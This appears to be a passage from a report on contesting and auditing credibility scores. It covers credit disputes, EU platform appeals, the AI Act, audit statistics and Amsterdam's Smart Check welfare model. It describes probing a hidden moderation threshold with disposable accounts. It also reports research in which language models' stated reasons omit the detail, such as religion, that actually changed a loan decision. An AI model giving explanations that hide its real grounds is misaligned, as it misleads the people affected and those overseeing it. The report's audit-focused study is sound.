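The newcomer with 654 points, by contrast, has an accurate file, so a correction procedure would return the same score. He needs to show evidence that the score leaves out, such as payslips, to someone with the authority to act on it. Even if he succeeds, the next newcomer will get the same 654 points. Changing the scoring rule would take evidence about how newcomers as a group repay.

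The table compares two established procedures with a chatbot's treatment of a website.

| Step | US credit report | Decision by a platform in the EU | Chatbot that passes over a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of it | Notice after a refusal | Notice to the user | No notice |
| See the data | Copy of the file | Facts the platform relied on | No access |
| Get reasons | Main reasons for the refusal | The rule the user allegedly broke | At most, the model's own explanation |
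| Correct false data | Investigation, usually within 30 days | Appeal | Message to the developer |
| Dispute the conclusion | Request to the lender | Appeal | No procedure |
| Reach a human | If the lender agrees | Qualified staff must supervise appeals | No procedure |
| Spread the correction | Bureau tells recent recipients on request | Applies on that platform only | Separate request to each developer |

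### Credit disputes in the United States

An American lender that refuses an applicant must give the main reasons or offer to supply them. If it used a credit report, it must also name the bureau, and the applicant can then get a free copy. Applicants learn from this "adverse-action notice" that a score exists, but only after it has done some damage.

Errors in credit reports are common enough to make checking worthwhile. In a 2012 FTC study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help, and about 26% found at least one potentially serious error. After disputing errors, 13% saw a credit score change, and for 5% the change was large enough that they might have been paying too much for a loan. These figures are old, but few later studies have checked files as carefully.

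The FTC followed up with people who had unresolved credit report disputes and reported in 2015 that nearly 70% still believed something in their file was wrong. Some were probably mistaken, but a credit bureau often investigates by asking the company that supplied the entry whether it is correct, which is a weak test if that company made the error.

Disputing an inference is harder because a reason such as "short credit history" may be true, which leaves the applicant with nothing to correct. The most effective remedy is usually a general rule about which data a score may use. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule removing medical debts from credit reports, partly because they are poor predictors of whether someone will repay a loan. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that July, at the joint request of industry groups and the bureau's new leadership.

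### Appeals against platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post, suspend an account or reduce a post's visibility. The user can appeal to the platform, and can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

Users have appealed 165 million decisions to platforms since the law took effect, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission. An appeal is therefore often worth the effort. But the reversal rate is not the error rate for all moderation, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many people with a good case never appeal. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms and conditions, so most disputes concern a company's rules rather than the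 law.

The independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025. At that pace, they would review about one dispute for every 23,000 appeals that go to the platforms.

Their reversal rates also need careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, overturned more than three-quarters of the first 1,500 or so decisions it ruled on, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. But the centre often ruled for the user because the platform had sent it nothing to examine. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that the centre received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible cases.

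Appeals Centre Europe reports that in the year to March 2026 it disagreed with platforms in 65% of cases about posts removed for breaking the rules on restricted goods. For most account suspensions, however, platforms would not or could not supply the content the centre needed to judge the case. Suspensions are the disputes closest to a credibility score, because they concern the user and not just one post. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* describes talks between platforms, regulators and settlement bodies on how to solve the problem of missing content.

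People may never dispute a hidden trust score. The Commission says users can challenge a "shadow ban", in which a platform quietly limits an account's reach. But if a ranking model only predicts that readers will not like an author's posts, as on X, the platform may not consider the result a restriction that requires notice.

### The AI Act's duties and the right to an explanation

The AI Act permits many scores that affect people's lives but classes them as high-risk. The category includes AI for credit scoring and certain uses in policing and migration. Developers and users of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and provide for human oversight. Mondaq's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does.

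The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old model for years without meeting the new requirements, but the ban on social scoring applies to existing systems too.

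Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It applies when someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand what RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* calls "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an asylum seeker whose officer relied partly on software.

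Article 86's right to an explanation probably has little practical use before December 2027, when the rules that define a high-risk system start to apply, although the 2026 amendments did not postpone it by name. An article published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited effect even afterwards, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. Because the right is only to an explanation, a person who learns that the software was wrong must use another law to get the decision changed, or complain to a supervisory authority. Steptoe's *What Are the Rights Provided by the EU AI Act* says any person or company may complain.

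### When there is no decision to appeal

All these procedures start from something a person can point to, such as a refusal, a suspension or an entry in a file. Implicit weighting often produces no such event or record. NewsGuard asks a publisher for comment before it publishes a failing grade, but a chatbot that leaves out the same publisher's article sends no notice and may store no score. It may also cite the site when the next user words the question differently, so the publisher could discover a pattern only by asking many questions and comparing the citations.

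Defamation law helps only when a chatbot produces a false statement about someone, so it doesn't help a publisher that a chatbot leaves out of its answers. Even when there is a false statement, the case can be hard to win. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes, and Walters had not proved fault or any loss. The activist Robby Starbuck did better against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The two sides settled in August 2025.

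Part of this gap would be easy to close. A developer that blocks a site or gives it a fixed reliability weight could tell the publisher and hear an appeal. A preference that the model picked up in training is harder to contest, because no employee chose it and nobody can correct it by editing an entry in a file. The publisher would need tests across many questions and a developer willing to act on the results.

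### Does disclosure help manipulators?

Platforms and lenders often object that explaining their scores would teach dishonest people how to beat them. This is a real danger, because a spammer who knows that a filter looks for a certain phrase will stop using that phrase, and the filter will become useless.

Secrecy, however, protects a system least against its most determined opponents. Suppose a platform hides any account that posts more than a secret number of times a day, somewhere from 1 to 128. Someone with disposable accounts can test the middle of the range, see whether the account is hidden, and repeat the test on the half that remains. Seven accounts are enough, since 2⁷ = 128. An honest user with one account has nothing to compare it with. Real scores combine many signals, so they would take more trials, but people who can run many trials still have the advantage. The Telegram channel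 that asked its subscribers to vote down a Community Note did not need to know the formula.

How much disclosure weakens a score also depends on the signal. Nobody can quickly fake a 20-year-old bank account, so SCHUFA loses little by publishing how many points one adds. For a signal that is easy to fake, such as a news site's corrections policy, the better response may be to check whether the site actually corrects its errors. That check would improve the rating even if the scoring method stayed secret.

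Telling a person which of their own data counted against them, and why, reveals far less than publishing every weight in the score. If even that would expose how a fraud check works, an outsider can inspect the check in confidence, as with credit bureaus' trade secrets. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company must be able to show supervisors what data a score uses and why the resulting treatment is justified. A confidential review still puts the person at a disadvantage, because they cannot answer evidence they are not allowed to see.

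## How to audit a credibility score

To audit a credibility score, someone runs the system on many cases and compares the results with outcomes or with human judgments. An audit can show whether the scoring method is harsher on newcomers, small outlets or one side in politics, which an appeal to correct one score cannot.

### Ten steps

The order matters, because a mistake in an early step, such as a poor choice of reference rating, spoils every figure that comes later.

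1. State what the system scores and which decision depends on it. A chatbot that drops low-rated publishers, for example, needs a lower limit on false positives than a browser label does. The auditor should also define the population, such as all local news sites in Germany. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, warn that if a random sample of that population is impossible, the findings apply only to the population that the auditor did sample.

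2. Choose an outcome that can prove the score wrong, such as repayment. If none exists, use several reference ratings and report the results for each. Liao and Cao treat agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check as a sign that a model follows one professional standard, not as proof that it is right about any outlet.

3. Sample across popularity, language, region and political leaning. Mujahid and colleagues found that their method worked better on popular and American outlets than on obscure or foreign ones, so a test on famous American newspapers would have made it look too good. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which tested five models on 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, reports large differences between languages and topics.

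4. Record how often the system gives no score, and to whom. Suppose one model scores 60 of 100 outlets and gets 54 right, while another scores all 100 and gets 80 right. The first has the higher accuracy, 90% against 80%, but it leaves 40 outlets without a score.

5. Check that the system has identified the right party. Asking a model to describe an outlet before scoring it would expose mistakes like the one in which five models took a Lyme disease foundation for an animal-rights group.

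6. Repeat each question and vary its wording. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Huiqian Lai asked DeepSeek-V3.2 again about 249 genuine stories that it had called fake. The model now called 94 of them (38%) real, although Lai had used the setting meant to make answers most consistent. Those 249 probably included many borderline cases, so the rate for all stories would be lower. Telling the model to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker then corrected half of the remaining errors. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

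7. Change only the source's name, or only the person's group, and keep the rest of the text fixed. Only cases whose verdict changes count as evidence. If 30 of 500 articles become "unreliable" when the auditor replaces outlet A's name with outlet B's, and 10 change the other way, chance alone would produce so uneven a split only about twice in a thousand audits. The auditor must still decide whether B's record justifies the difference.

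8. Compare false positives by group, because overall accuracy can hide them. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of genuine entertainment stories fake, but only 7.4% of genuine hard news. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no meaningful gap, so one model's result says little about another's.

9. Test calibration in each group separately, because a score can be well calibrated overall but too harsh on newcomers. This takes a lot of data. Measuring a default rate of 5% to within one percentage point requires about 1,800 borrowers with similar scores.

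10. Keep measuring after launch, since applicants change, people adapt and developers update their models. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, which would reveal some of the errors that selective labels hide.

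### How many outlets an audit needs

Suppose a model wrongly labels 25% of reliable outlets in one group "unreliable", against 15% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power. The auditor also wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. With groups of equal size, the formula that Singh and colleagues give becomes:

outlets per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

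Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.25 and 0.15:

7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 247

The audit therefore needs about 250 reliable outlets in each group. Unreliable outlets don't count towards this number, because they cannot be false positives. If half the outlets in a group are reliable, the auditor has to start with about 500 from that group.

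The next table shows the chance of detecting the same gap with other sample sizes.

| Reliable outlets in each group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 250 | 80% |
| 500 | 98% |

With 40 outlets in each group, the auditor would expect about 10 wrong labels in one group and 6 in the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. Four such audits in five would find no statistically significant difference, and a careless reader might conclude that the model was fair. The fifth would exaggerate the problem, because with so few outlets the measured gap must be about 17 points to be significant. Reporting the margin of error would avoid both mistakes. For 10 wrong labels against 6, the margin runs from −7 to +27 points, so the result is compatible with both no bias and a very large bias.

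Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data. To detect a difference between 20% and 15%, an auditor needs about 900 reliable outlets in each group. An auditor who makes ten comparisons also needs a stricter limit on false alarms, which raises the number of outlets needed in each group for the original gap from 250 to about 420.

Some groups are too small for an audit to determine whether a system treats them differently. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates that if a system gives 40% of the whole population a negative result, a group of ten needs at least eight negative results before the difference is significant. In a group of three, even three negative results would not be enough, because chance alone would produce them 6% of the time (0.4³). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that auditors who apply one fixed limit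 to groups of every size raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam followed much of this procedure when it built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. In effect, the model scored how much officials should trust what an applicant had told them. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports audited it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published the results in June 2025.

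Smart Check used 15 details, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender and nationality, and dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients. It chose a type of model that staff could inspect to see how it worked. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

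Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's welfare model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently.

#### Choosing a definition of fairness

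The first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but which group did worse depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

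Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The figures imply that investigators had judged 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When groups differ like this, making one measure equal usually makes another less equal. If investigators had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the labels would also hide some of the model's errors.

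The city decided to equalize the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

#### Reweighting and the pilot

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

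To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the reverse cases. This nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it substantially increased the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the model's bias against full-time parents.

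The city's internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, said that Smart Check judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports and its partners found that it also sent more people to investigators than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

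The city's own summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to it, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination.

The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low, because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life does. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though part of it may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 9% of men and 11% of women, for example, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,500 applicants of each sex. Either way, passing tests on old applications could not establish that the model was fair on new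 ones.

Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back to them was also a choice. The Participation Council had a more basic complaint that bias testing could not resolve. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

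### Does it help to split the verdict into criteria?

A model can give an outlet one overall rating, or it can answer narrower questions and a simple program can combine the answers. NewsGuard's analysts also work through separate criteria, and under Chua's readable trail, software would do the same. Using separate questions makes errors easier to trace, but the evidence that it makes ratings more accurate is weaker than it first appears.

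Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 eighteen questions about each outlet, such as what its stance was towards Ukraine, and trained a classifier on the answers. The classifier matched Media Bias/Fact Check's three-level grade for factual reporting 81% of the time. When the researchers gave models only the outlet's name and asked for the grade directly, the best model was right 56% of the time, slightly less than the 57% they would have got by grading every outlet "high".

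Much of the gain may come from training, because the classifier had learned from thousands of outlets graded by Media Bias/Fact Check, while the models asked directly had no such examples. The researchers' test on political leaning is a fairer comparison, since both versions were trained. In that test, questions that used the fact-checkers' own definitions of left and right were about one to five percentage points more accurate than the researchers' questions.

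Eldifrawi and colleagues' method has a model judge separate features of an outlet's articles without being told the outlet's name. They tested it on 60 sites with articles newer than the model. The combined result matched Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating (low, medium or high) 92% of the time, though with so few sites the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. GPT-5.5, asked to rate the same sites from its own knowledge, matched it 56% of the time, but here too only the researchers' method had been trained on the fact-checkers' ratings.

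The separate judgments let the researchers see why the system failed. Their collection contained only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so the system rated the whole site highly credible, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates its credibility low. For another site, act.tv, one recent article counted for 71% of the result, and the model had misjudged that article. All the errors they analysed involved sites with fewer than eight articles in the collection. A developer could therefore withhold a rating until the system has at least eight articles from a site, a remedy that nobody could have found from the overall accuracy.

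### Why a model's reasons need testing too

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before, so the explanation may not name what changed the verdict. Models' stated preferences between sources often differ from their actual choices, and the same problem affects decisions about people.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for unstated influences on a language model's decisions. One language model proposes details that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's religion or the formality of their writing. The program then adds or removes each detail, compares the tested model's decisions, and checks whether that model gave the detail as a reason. The researchers tested seven models on decisions about job applications, loans and university admissions.

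The loan test used pairs of applications that were identical except for one sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the model's decision, the model gave religion as a reason only 12% of the time. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable for one applicant and said good credit outweighed it for the other. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

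The method can miss influences that the first model does not propose. It also cannot determine whether an influence is unfair, since fluency in Spanish, for example, may be relevant to some jobs.

An auditor can test a model's stated reason by changing the feature it cites. If a model says that it distrusts a site for lacking a corrections policy, the auditor can add one to the page and ask again. The same test works for explanations that people propose. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai suspected that gossipy writing might make models doubt true stories, and had 50 such stories rewritten as sober news reports. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five of the stories fake before the rewrite and five after it. For GPT-5.2, the number rose from 11 to 16, so style alone could not explain the errors.

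### Who can get access

Anyone who can submit cases to a system can carry out most of the ten steps. But outside testers cannot see the training data or which people and sources the system scores in practice. They may also be testing a different version from the one a bank or agency uses.

Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code of a welfare-scoring system in Rotterdam. Amsterdam handed over its models and documents at once, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

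Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about 25 services so far, according to a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). This could eventually help researchers study how ChatGPT weighs sources.

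The right to data is meant for studying risks to society as a whole, such as harm to elections, and does not cover credit bureaus or migration offices. The law also never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this gap by offering only anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. To compare false positives by group, a researcher needs the score and the correct answer for each account, so a count of restricted accounts would not be enough.

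Researchers' access to platform data has been slow to arrive. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow posts, the year after Twitter ended free access to its data (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access and gave it six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

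The largest platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and reports by outside auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. The outlet that published it has built a search tool for them. The auditors assess a platform's safeguards against broad risks, so a platform can receive a favourable report even if no one has measured how often a trust score is wrong.

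Regulators can demand records that a company or agency would refuse to give anyone else. Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, inspected a system that the national social insurance agency had used since 2013 to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Amnesty International called for an end to the system in November 2024, but the agency didn't stop using it until the inspection was under way, Computer Weekly reports. Even a regulator cannot obtain data that nobody recorded, such as how many people with low risk scores made the same mistakes as people with high ones.
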